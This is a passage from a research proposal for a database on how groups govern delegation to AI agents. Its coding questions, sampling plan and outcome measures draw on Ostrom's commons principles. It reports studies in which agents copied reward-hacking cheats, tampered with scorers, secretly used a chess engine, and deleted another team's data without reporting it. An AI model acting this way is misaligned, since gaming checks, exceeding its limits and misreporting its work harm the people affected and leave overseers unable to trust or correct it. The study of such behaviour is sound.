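Harm grew by about two-thirds while exposure tripled, so the rate of harm fell by nearly half. The team therefore classified the trend as "Mitigating", but that label can sound too comforting, since 1.6 million more conversations went badly in the second year than in the first. When the team allowed for uncertainty in its estimates, "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

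The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable replies. A mistake in the overall number of users therefore largely cancels out of the rate, but a mistake in the reply figures directly affects it. The apparent improvement depends on OpenAI's figures for its own models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. Still, the estimate is far more informative than a count of incidents. After removing duplicates and general stories, the team found only one individual case in the OECD monitor for 2024 and three for 2025, because a bad reply rarely makes the news unless someone is physically harmed.

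A delegation database could borrow the question format, the tiers and the option to abstain, but it would also need a way to account for differences in how much harm goes unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods, so a source that misses the same share of harm in both still shows the trend correctly. The share missed differs between monitored and unmonitored settings, which could bias a comparison of the two.

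### A sampling plan

The sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw their cases, should come from sources compiled without regard to whether AI caused trouble. It should list the groups that existed on a fixed past date, such as 1 January 2026, so that it includes projects that people have since abandoned. The team would divide the frame into strata and sample each one separately, so that easily observed software projects don't dominate the sample.

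| Stratum | Starting list | What the team may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects | Active code repositories, small as well as popular | Changes written by agents that leave no label |
| University departments | National lists of universities | AI use that staff or students conceal |
| Teams in firms | Business registers | Firms that refuse to take part |
| Public agencies | Lists of agencies, with algorithm registers as a supplement | Officials' unofficial use of AI |

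Most entries on these lists won't be delegation settings. The team would draw entries at random and screen them with a short form. The form would cover the five-part test and whether anyone monitors the use of AI. The team could then choose enough monitored and unmonitored settings within each stratum to compare them. If a firm refuses, the team should record its size and industry before drawing a replacement, so others can see which kinds of firm are missing.

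At least half the cases in each stratum should be uneventful, meaning the team found no public sign of trouble when it selected them. Without this quota, coders would tend to choose the cases with the most to read. But a quota also makes the sample unrepresentative, so the team must record each case's chance of selection. Suppose 2,000 software projects pass the screening and 100 of them have had public trouble. If the team draws 30 of the 100 and 30 of the other 1,900, half its sample has had public trouble, although only 5% of the projects have. Each troubled case represents about three projects, and each uneventful case about 63. To estimate how common trouble is, an analyst must weight the cases by these numbers.

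Some of the uneventful projects will have had trouble that nobody reported, so researchers should study a small random subsample in the field. They could interview maintainers, show them concrete scenarios as Mittal and colleagues did, and check request logs themselves instead of relying on each group's own monitoring. If they studied 20 of the 30 uneventful projects and found hidden trouble in two, the best estimate for all 1,900 would be 190 projects, nearly twice as many as had trouble in public. With so few visits, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 600, which is too wide a range to correct rates precisely. But if researchers found hidden trouble often in unmonitored settings and rarely in monitored ones, they would know that the database made unmonitored settings look better than they were.

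This plan combines two of the strategies that Poteete and Ostrom compared, coding existing texts and doing new fieldwork. Incident databases and Reddit posts can supplement it with serious harms that are too rare to appear in a random sample. Coders should record how they found each case, and analysts should exclude cases found through reports of harm when they estimate how common harm is.

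## Variables for the rules and the setting

Coders have to ask the same questions about every case in the sample. Ostrom's principles are general statements about fisheries, forests and canals, so someone must decide what each one means for a group that delegates to AI. Coders must also describe the setting, because a rule that works for agents that only make suggestions may fail for agents that act on their own.

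### Earlier translations of the principles

Garrido-Merchán stays closest to Ostrom's wording. Boundaries cover who belongs to a community and what it pools, such as a dataset or an allocation of computing power. Monitoring becomes the ability to audit where data came from, how models behave, and how much energy they use. The right to organise becomes legal recognition for trusts, cooperatives, foundations and licences. These definitions suit people who build AI together, but a group that rents a commercial coding agent can rarely audit its training data, so the people coding its case need questions about things the group can observe.

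*From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives the principles a mathematical role through the Price equation, which biologists use to study how traits spread. For groups of equal size whose members pass on their traits unchanged, the equation is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

Here *z* is how much a member cooperates, *w* is how well that member does, and *W* and *Z* are the averages for each group. The left side is the change in average cooperation, multiplied by average success. The first term on the right is positive if cooperative groups do better than other groups. The second is negative if, within a typical group, the less cooperative members do better than the others. On this account, Ostrom's principles weaken the advantage of selfish members while leaving people free to experiment. For example, a contributor who sends untested changes in bulk may get more merged than a careful colleague,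 and a limit on open requests would shrink that advantage. The equation can't show which principle matters most, but coders could use it to ask whether members who break the rules do better than members who follow them.

Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, prefers a wider checklist. Ruan starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Crossing these four tasks with one another gives sixteen cells. Ruan objects that Ostrom's framework for analysing institutions concentrates on particular sets of rules and doesn't systematically cover every task. Ostrom's eight principles do omit the last of Parsons's tasks, since none of them concerns how a society teaches and preserves its values.

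Whether this counts as a gap depends on the scheme, which Ruan describes as an interpretive aid rather than an empirical claim. But the missing topic is probably important for AI. Many of Ostrom's irrigators learned what their neighbours expected by growing up among them, so she could take the teaching for granted. An agent's values come from the company that trained it and the instructions its user wrote, and the group may have no say in either. Ruan also used 64 yes-or-no questions to assess the network of tools and forums around OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. At most 19% of the answers were yes, and Ruan found nothing that anchored the agents' conduct in common values. A codebook for AI delegation should therefore record how new members and their agents learn what the group expects.

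### The principles as coding questions

The coding manual in the supplement to *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* is the best model for the questions. It has 16 numbered questions about the principles, some with follow-ups, and a summary entry for each principle. Each variable has a definition, instructions on when to use it and when not to, and boxes for a typical example and for one that comes close but doesn't count. Many of these boxes contain only the words "NEED EXAMPLE", and the team describes the manual as a first step that it has not fully tested. The layout is still worth copying if someone fills the boxes from trial cases before the main coding starts.

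The table below lists thirteen proposed questions, one for each principle except 4A, which has two. The last row covers the teaching of values. Blanks and "not applicable" have the same meanings as before.

| Principle | Question for AI delegation | Answers | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | Is it clear which people or organisations may delegate to AI here? | 1: the rules admit some and keep others out. 0: anyone may, or the rules conflict. | A policy, membership list or permission setting |
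| 1B. Resource boundaries | Has the group settled what it is protecting and how much of it there is? | 1: it names the resource and a quantity, such as 40 reviewing hours a week. 0: members disagree, or have left the matter open. | A statement, budget or rota |
| 2A. Local fit | Do the limits on delegation suit the amount of the resource? | 1: the group set or changed them with its own capacity in mind. 0: they ignore a known shortage. | The stated reason for a limit, compared with the workload |
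| 2B. Proportionality | Do members who use more of the resource also put more into it? | 1: heavy users review, test or pay more. 0: they don't. | A rule that links the two, or records of both |
| 3. Collective choice | Can most people under the AI rules help to change them? | 1: they can vote, or propose changes that get an answer. 0: others decide without them. | A proposal from an ordinary member and the response |
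| 4A. Monitoring of use | Does anyone check how members and their agents use the resource? | 1: yes, regularly. 0: no, or only after trouble. | Logs, audits or a named monitor |
| 4A. Monitoring of the resource | Does anyone track how much of the resource is left? | 1: yes, regularly. 0: no. | A backlog count or a record of hours |
| 4B. Accountable monitors | Do those who monitor the AI systems answer to the people affected? | 2: affected people do the monitoring or can remove the monitors. 1: monitors report to them, and the operator can't block the findings. 0: monitors answer only to the operator. | Terms of appointment, dismissal and publication |
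| 5. Graduated sanctions | Do repeated or serious breaches bring heavier consequences for whoever runs the agent? | 1: at least two levels. 0: one fixed penalty, or none. | A scale of penalties, or two cases with different ones |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Can members settle a dispute over AI use quickly and cheaply? | 1: a named person or body does this. 0: disputes drag on or cost too much. | A dispute, with dates |
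| 7. Right to organise | Do employers, platforms and governments let the group make its own AI rules? | 1: they accept the rules. 0: they override or forbid them. | A grant of authority, or a conflict and its result |
| 8. Nested layers | If the group is part of a larger body, do the AI rules at each level fit together? | 1: they do. 0: they conflict, or one level has none. | Rules from at least two levels |
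| Values (added) | Does the group teach new members and their agents what it expects? | 2: both. 1: only people or only agents. 0: neither. | A guide, mentoring, or instructions that agents read |

Some of these answers differ from those in the Arizona State manual. Its coders enter 0 for user boundaries if they can't tell from the text who has rights, but here the entry stays blank in that case. "Anyone may contribute" is coded 0 here because the rule is clear but excludes nobody.

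The manual's first question about proportionality is whether users consider the rules fair. Its typical sign of fairness is that most users obey the rules, but people may also obey an unfair rule because they have no choice. Requests sent and reviews done are easier to compare, at least where a group keeps records.

The manual counts a place where users exchange information as a way to resolve conflicts, with a note that this needs more discussion. Nearly every software project has a chat channel, so nearly all would qualify. The question in this database therefore requires an actual dispute.

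### Written rules and rules in use

Each of the thirteen questions should have two fields, one for the written rule and one for the rule in use. Suppose a project's policy bans unlabeled AI-written changes, but maintainers merge them whenever the code looks good. Another project may have no written policy, although everyone knows that one maintainer closes any request whose author can't explain it. A single field would give both projects a 1 or both a 0, depending on the coder's habits.

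The Arizona State manual mixes written rules with practice. Coders using it ignore enforcement when they judge boundaries and sanctions, but they give a 0 to users who have a legal right to manage a resource and don't exercise it. Each instruction is defensible, but an analyst who compares boundaries with the right to manage is comparing a written rule with a practice. All three Maharashtra communities mentioned earlier had graduated sanctions on paper, but they differed in whether anyone applied them.

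The manual's method for finding rules in use comes from Ostrom, who suggested looking at what people tell a newcomer. An interviewer can ask a maintainer what a new contributor gets wrong in the first month and who corrects it. The answers will often contradict the policy. A coder can also check public records. If a project says it bans people after two warnings, the coder can look for someone who received a third.

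Formal arrangements are easier to find than informal ones, which can bias the scores. Ruan noticed this with groups that vote through blockchain software. The votes leave a permanent public record, but the discussions that give them legitimacy take place in chat rooms and calls, so a coder may give the voting system too much credit. Some rules may not appear in any text because software enforces them. Garrido-Merchán argues that technical limits govern just as rules in use do. If a repository automatically refuses a fourth open request from the same account, the coder should enter a working limit even if nobody wrote it down.

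If no member broke a rule during the period, the in-use field for its sanction should contain "no occasion", because a 0 would count against groups whose members behave well. Each written rule should also have an adoption date, so that analysts can see whether it came before or after the trouble it was meant to prevent.

### Whom do embedded assessors answer to?

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies agreed to host embedded assessors, who work inside a company but belong to an outside organisation. Such assessors are a hard test for question 4B. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*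 (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Apollo Research has described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

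| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can require redactions, and METR may disclose that it did. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo Research publishes reports and may explain the conditions and limits of its work. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | An on-site team for six weeks, to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Transluce reports to the company and to the public. |

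Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. Coders should record the signed terms as the rules, rather than what was promised in public.

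In a fishing village, the people a guard watches also suffer if the guard fails, and they may choose the guard. At an AI company, assessors watch the company and its models, and the company decides which assessors to let in, but the harm may fall on the public. The Arizona State manual lists nine ways to fill a monitor's post, such as rotation among users or selection by a local government, but none of them shows whether the people who choose the monitor would also be harmed if the monitor failed.

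METR seems fairly independent of Anthropic, but that does not make it accountable to the people affected. The public can read METR's reports but cannot appoint, instruct or dismiss it. With a yes-or-no question, coders would have to group METR with either a company's own security staff or a guard whom the villagers elected. Question 4B therefore has a middle answer, which fits METR's written terms at Anthropic. It also fits the terms of Apollo Research and Transluce, though only on a generous reading, because OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays.

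METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why the in-use field matters. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help rival developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps, but readers could not check the reasoning for themselves. The in-use entry should probably stay at 1 because Anthropic did not block the conclusions, and it would fall to 0 if a company did. The subject was unusually sensitive, and a report on safety procedures might need fewer redactions. The in-use entries for Apollo Research and Transluce stay blank until they have published.

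Few software projects will host assessors like these, but the same difficulty occurs on a small scale. If an insurance firm's IT department watches the agents that answer customers' complaints, the case is coded 0, because the department is accountable to managers and the customers may not know it exists.

### Where the translation strains

Agents are harder to count than a village's boats because a user can start forty copies of an agent in a minute. Counting delegators instead, as the five-part test does, doesn't solve this problem, because accounts are almost as easy to create. Ruan describes an attack on ClawHub, a public store of add-ons for OpenClaw agents, in which someone uploaded 1,184 malicious packages. The store required only a GitHub account at least a week old, so anyone it banned could return with another account.

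Under a limit of three open requests per account, a person with forty accounts can have 120 open requests. Coders should therefore enter 0 in the in-use field for question 1A if they find that people the group has banned or limited often return under new names. For similar reasons, the number of registered agents is a poor measure of a group's size. In a study that Ruan cites, only about 12% of the more than 770,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were active.

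Graduated sanctions work partly because people learn from them. A fisher who pays a small fine knows that the next one will be larger. An agent has no money to lose, and it may repeat the breach unless someone changes its memory or instructions. Ruan proposes linking every agent to the person behind it, so that the penalty reaches someone who cares about it. Question 5 follows this approach. A group can also restrict the agent, for example by removing its right to submit changes. Coders should record such restrictions separately, because they prevent a breach without anyone learning from it.

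Software agents may also copy an offence that the group has already punished. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions, some of which used a cheat to pass an automated check. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied it even when the label said "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

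Open-source projects usually leave rejected requests in public view, so people can see what the project won't accept. If Vaid's results apply to these projects, agents could learn to cheat from the same record. The results may not apply well, since an ordinary project has human reviewers and fewer automatic checks to fool. A database could help settle this by recording whether rejected AI work stays visible to other agents.

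The principle of proportional costs and benefits is difficult to apply because the company that provides the agents is usually outside the group. Suppose two hundred contributors each pay $20 a month for a coding agent. The provider receives $4,000, and the project's reviewers do a hundred extra hours of unpaid work. An irrigation association also deals with outsiders, such as the firm that sells it pumps, but a pump doesn't change after it is sold, whereas an AI company can change an agent's price or default behaviour overnight.

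Question 2B, on proportionality, should compare members only. If coders treated the provider as a member, almost every group would get a 0, and the question would no longer distinguish between groups. An optional question can record what the members pay the provider and whether the provider gives anything back, such as money or free reviewing tools for the maintainers.

### Questions about the setting

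Twelve questions describe the setting. The last two, on who makes the rules and whether anyone can stop all the agents, follow from the earlier discussion of firms.

| Variable | Answers | Evidence or counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Agents only suggest; act after approval; act while someone watches; act unwatched | Permission settings, and how often people really approve |
| Reversibility | Members can undo a typical mistake within a day; only slowly or at high cost; never | A past mistake, or technical documents |
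| Speed | Actions an agent can take before a person could notice and stop it: under 10; 10 to 1,000; more | Logs or a short test |
| Number of users | People or organisations that delegated during the period, with a separate count of others affected | Active users, not registered ones |
| Dependence on one provider | Share of delegators who rely on the most common provider | A survey, labels or purchase records |
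| Ease of exit | A member can stop delegating freely; at some cost; only by leaving the group | Interviews, and members who tried |
| Stakes | Worst realistic harm: lost time; lost money; damage to rights or health; death | The task, judged before the coder sees the outcome |
| Legal duties | Duties to disclose AI use, have a person check it, or report incidents | The law or contract, with place and date |
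| Model and version | Name, version, dates and tools, or "unidentified" | Settings, invoices or labels on the work |
| Measured tendency to misbehave | Score, test, and date of the test | A published result for that exact version |
| Rule-maker | Members; managers; an outside body; nobody | Who made the last change |
| Common stop | One authority can stop every agent: yes or no | A named power, and whether anyone has used it |

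Speed and reversibility need separate entries. An agent that rewrites a thousand files in a minute may do no lasting harm if the project can restore yesterday's copy, while one mistaken email to a patient can't be unsent. Ease of exit is close to one of the outcomes the database should explain, the loss of the ability to stop, so coders should judge it as it stood when the case began and record later changes under the outcome variables.

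A group's dependence on one provider can change without any decision by the group. Ruan notes that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, which put a social network used by agents with many different owners under one company's control. If only one of two groups could easily move elsewhere, they could have equally good rules before such a purchase and very different choices after it.

The model's own conduct may be the easiest variable to overlook. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, with each model's result averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, by reaching a goal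 in a way that defeats its purpose, or by crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent's user would have seen a completed task, and the other team would have borne the loss.

In a test built to find cheating, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Real work contains fewer temptations, so the rates in practice should be lower. But a difference this large between models could easily hide the effect of a rule or be mistaken for one.

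In the imaginary example below, a rule has no effect. Trouble occurs in 10% of groups that use a careful model and in 50% of groups that use a careless one, with or without the rule.

| | Groups with a careful model | Groups with a careless model | Groups with trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 30, of which 3 have trouble | 10, of which 5 have trouble | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Without the rule | 10, of which 1 has trouble | 30, of which 15 have trouble | 16 of 40 (40%) |

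A researcher who didn't know which model each group used would conclude that the rule halves the risk. This mistake is likely because groups that are careful about their rules may also be careful about which model they use.

Coders should record the specific model version as well as the provider, because models from the same provider can behave differently. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, both far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If nobody has tested the version that a group uses, coders should leave the score blank rather than use a similar model's score.

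A score also applies only to the test that produced it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess to show its own ability. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability", asking the model to rely on its own thinking, and it used the program in none of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but a model that still cheated half the time would have only about a 3% chance of five clean attempts (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

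This result makes the variable harder to interpret, because a group's rules may change how its agents behave. A clear instruction file could make a model with a bad score perform well. Coders should therefore enter the published score unadjusted, with the name and date of the test, and record the group's own instructions under the question on values. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that, for many risks, the way an AI company supervises a model and reacts to warning signs matters as much as what the model is like. The database should cover both models and rules, since either alone would leave out part of the explanation.

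### A core of 25 questions

The core consists of thirteen questions about rules and twelve about the setting, which coders answer for every case. Each question about rules has two fields, so the core needs 38 entries. At ten minutes per entry, one coder would need a little over six hours for a case, and two coders would need about 1,270 hours in total for a hundred cases. At the same pace, answering the CPR project's 455 questions for a hundred cases would take two coders about 15,000 hours. Finding and reading the documents would take additional time, as would coding the outcome variables.

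A question belongs in the core if it passes three tests. Researchers must need it, either to examine one of the principles or to rule out another explanation for the outcome. Coders must be able to answer it for most cases from documents and a single interview. And the answers must differ between cases, which is why the core has no question about whether a group uses new technology. The question about legal duties barely passes the third test, because many groups in one country will have the same duties. But without it, researchers comparing countries could credit a group for something the law required.

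Leadership fails the second test because, as Brooks and colleagues found, documents often leave leaders out. It goes into the optional part, and coders fill it in only after an interview.

| Optional question | When to ask it |
|---|---|
| Does the group have an energetic leader, and what would happen if that person left? | In every interview |
| Do members rely on one another's promises? | In every interview |
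| Did trouble lead the group to adopt this rule? | When the records or members can date both |
| How did the monitors get their post, who pays them, and are they competent? | When 4A shows that monitors exist |
| What may the operator remove from a monitor's report, and may the monitor say so? | When monitors come from outside |
| How many agents or accounts may one member run? | When the group limits requests |
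| Does rejected AI work stay visible to other agents? | When agents can read the group's records |
| What do members pay the provider, and does it give anything back? | When the provider is outside the group |
| Do members who break the rules do better than those who follow them? | When records show both |

Software projects, universities and firms can each add their own supplement, as IFRI's research centres did. A university might include a question on whether students may appeal when an AI system has helped to mark their work, and a software project might include one on whether agents may merge changes.

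Some optional questions may explain more than the core ones, but after this cut analysts will have too few answers to notice. Coders can return to the saved policies and discussions later, but they can't recover what people remembered at the time unless an interviewer recorded it. Interviewers should therefore ask about leaders and promises every time, from the start, even if nobody codes the answers for a year.

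## Measuring outcomes

Answers about a case's rules and setting explain little unless coders also record how the case turned out. Commons researchers have long disagreed about what a good outcome is, so whether a case counts as a success can depend on whose definition the coder uses.

*Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* compares three definitions of success. Ostrom called an institution successful if it let people achieve productive results despite the constant temptation to leave the work to others, so her main concern was collective action. Cox and colleagues required successful long-term environmental management. The Arizona State team scored 21 outcome variables: twelve on the condition of the resource and its equipment, four on trust and rule-following, four on equity, and one on overall success, which required sustainable use without conflict.

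Suppose a fishing village agrees on a catch limit and everyone obeys it, but the limit is too high and the fish slowly disappear. Under Ostrom's definition, the villagers get some credit because they overcame the temptation to cheat. Cox and colleagues would probably have left the outcome blank, because the village has neither good environmental management nor a clear breakdown of collective action. The Arizona State team would judge the case a failure, but its separate entries would show that the villagers kept their rules while the fish declined. A researcher could then look for the problem in the limit rather than in the villagers' compliance.

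Araral regards the definition of success as one of two specification errors in the work of Cox and colleagues, and the Arizona State team concedes that his criticisms may apply to its own study. Agrawal argues more broadly that commons scholars have used vague words such as "sustainability", "success" and "long-term viability" without saying which outcome they mean. In *Studying the commons, governing common-pool resource outcomes* (2014), he asks researchers to separate social from ecological outcomes and to study how different outcomes relate to one another, which they can't do if the database records only whether each case succeeded.

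The Arizona State questions are a good starting point because most of them are concrete. Coders rate trust as high if people take one another's spoken promises seriously and low if they rarely make such promises. To measure equity, they record whether the worst-off users have lost their benefits or suffered substantial harm. They also judge the condition of equipment at the start and end of the period, with a special code for damage from a natural disaster that users could neither prevent nor repair. A database of AI delegation needs a similar code for outside shocks, such as a price cut by an AI company. Other definitions are less useful. For example, the Arizona State manual defines the quality of a catch as the effort needed to obtain it, which doesn't measure whether the fish are good to eat.

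### Five outcomes, recorded separately

A database of AI delegation could record five outcomes for each case.

| Outcome | Scale | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of what the group shares | At the start and end: plenty to spare; enough; some shortage; severe shortage. A separate mark shows whether an outside event caused the change. | Waiting times, reviewers' hours, and the judgement of someone who knows similar groups |
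| Harm per exposure | Harms per 1,000 delegated tasks, or "unknown" | Fault reports, complaints and field checks, compared with task logs |
| Quality of the work | Share of a random sample that an outside expert accepts without a serious correction | Finished work, without labels that reveal who or what produced it |
| Distribution of gains and losses | For each role: better off, unchanged or worse off. Also, whether anyone suffered substantial harm. | Time records, payments, and interviews with people in every role |
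| Retained collective control | Four signs, described below | Decisions and their dates, tests without AI, and records of objections |

Some of these outcomes can improve while others get worse. Code may be excellent while its reviewers are exhausted, and a firm may save money while its customers wait longer for an answer. The interviews on gains and losses should therefore include people who don't delegate anything themselves.

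Coders need a different question for the first outcome when a group shares only a decision or a rule. For the hiring panel described earlier, they could ask how often several members make the same mistake about an applicant.

To calculate harm per exposure, coders need consistent counts of harms as well as the exposure estimates described earlier. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two entries described two harms, while the twelve described between 10,014 and 110,025, because one entry can cover a single person or a whole population of users. The total rises sixfold if coders count entries and at least five-thousandfold if they count harms, and neither figure measures how much more dangerous the chatbots became.

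### Signs that a group is still in control

A group retains collective control if it can change or end a delegation it no longer wants and continue its work afterwards. Coders can't observe this ability directly, but they can look for four signs of it.

| Sign | Scale | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| The group changed or stopped a delegation when it decided to. | 2: fully. 1: partly. 0: it tried and failed. "Gave up": members wanted to but thought it hopeless. "No wish": nobody wanted to. | Votes and announcements, compared with what agents did afterwards, and interviews |
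| The change took effect quickly. | Days from the decision until the last agent complied | Dated decisions and activity logs |
| People can still do the task without AI. | Average score without AI, as a percentage of the score when the case began | A short test of randomly chosen members on ordinary tasks |
| Objections change decisions. | Share of objections that led to a change, and share that received only a reasoned reply | Discussion threads, appeals and complaints |

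Groups that gave up on stopping their agents and groups that never wanted to stop them need separate codes ("gave up" and "no wish"), because neither leaves a public record and the two would otherwise look the same. A group that has never wanted to stop its agents provides no evidence about whether it could. Researchers could test this with a drill in which everyone pauses their agents for a day, and see which work continues. Members who know the date will prepare for it, so the drill probably makes a group look somewhat more capable than it is.

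An agent may also stop before a person can take over. For agents that work without step-by-step approval, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring both how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover and how long they take to reach "competent control". A maintainer might acknowledge an alert in two minutes and then need three days to understand what forty agents have done to the code.

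Product documents give only limited help with these signs. Most of the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but with five of the 30, a user who has sent a request can't easily intervene until the agent finishes. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for such controls in 63 public sources on AI agents, 46 of them research papers. They found that 37 sources clearly described records of what agents did, but only six clearly described where a person or policy could stop an action, two how to recover from a mistake, and one how to challenge a decision. They chose sources for their technical detail, so typical documents may contain even less. Companies may also have controls they don't describe publicly. Coders will therefore find out fairly easily what agents did, but will usually need interviews to learn whether anyone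 could have stopped them.

### What approvals and interruptions reveal

Many groups rely on a person to approve what an agent does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. This figure can't show whether users are in control, because attentive users would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were safe.

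Anthropic therefore commissioned a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

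Anthropic was arguing for that check, which replaces most approval requests in its "auto mode". The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own code. Ordinary users may be more careful, and they do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. But a test with planted errors measures attention far better than an approval rate does. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends a similar test, in which reviewers see incorrect proposals and the system blocks the action before it can do harm. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

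Anthropic also compared the harm done with and without manual approval, using only sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Among these, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These rates don't apply to all sessions, and the comparison could mislead if the system flags one kind of session more readily.

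Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes as people gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

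The company also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions, with no data on whether customers checked the work later.

These measures concern how individuals supervise their own agents, and a project whose contributors are all attentive could still be unable to agree on a limit. The figures also depend on a product's settings. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users. A coder who compared a project's approvals before and after that change might conclude that its contributors had come to trust their agents more, when most of them had just kept the new default.

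### Testing people without the AI

The best way to learn whether people can still do a task is to take the AI away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. The researchers gave an AI assistant to 191 of them, chosen at random, then removed it without warning and set everyone the same three problems. People who had used the assistant did worse on these problems and were less persistent.

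Other experiments have mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews two of them. In a study by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In one by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both studies, people retained more if they used the AI to understand the work than if they had it do the work. But they chose how to use it, so existing differences between them may explain the result. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI harmed performance without the assistant afterward, but it tested people immediately after the task, so it provides little evidence about lasting skill.

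Coders should not use people's results with AI to estimate what they can do alone. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people performed better with the assistant than they later did alone. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked.

Longer studies suggest that good results can conceal a loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites Strömberg and colleagues, who used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. HMP Global Learning Network reports on Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies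 before they began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Neither study assigned people to AI at random, so other changes may explain part of the differences. But a database that recorded only homework scores and colonoscopies with AI would have missed both declines.

The direction of these effects varies too much for coders to infer from heavy use of AI that skill has declined. They need test scores from early in the case and from later, so that they can compare the two.

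### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured loss of control more directly, though for individuals. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A conversation seldom reveals someone's true values, so the team mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm. For actions, the potential would be mild if a user asked whether to send a message now, and severe if they handed over many decisions in several areas of life.

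The team analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

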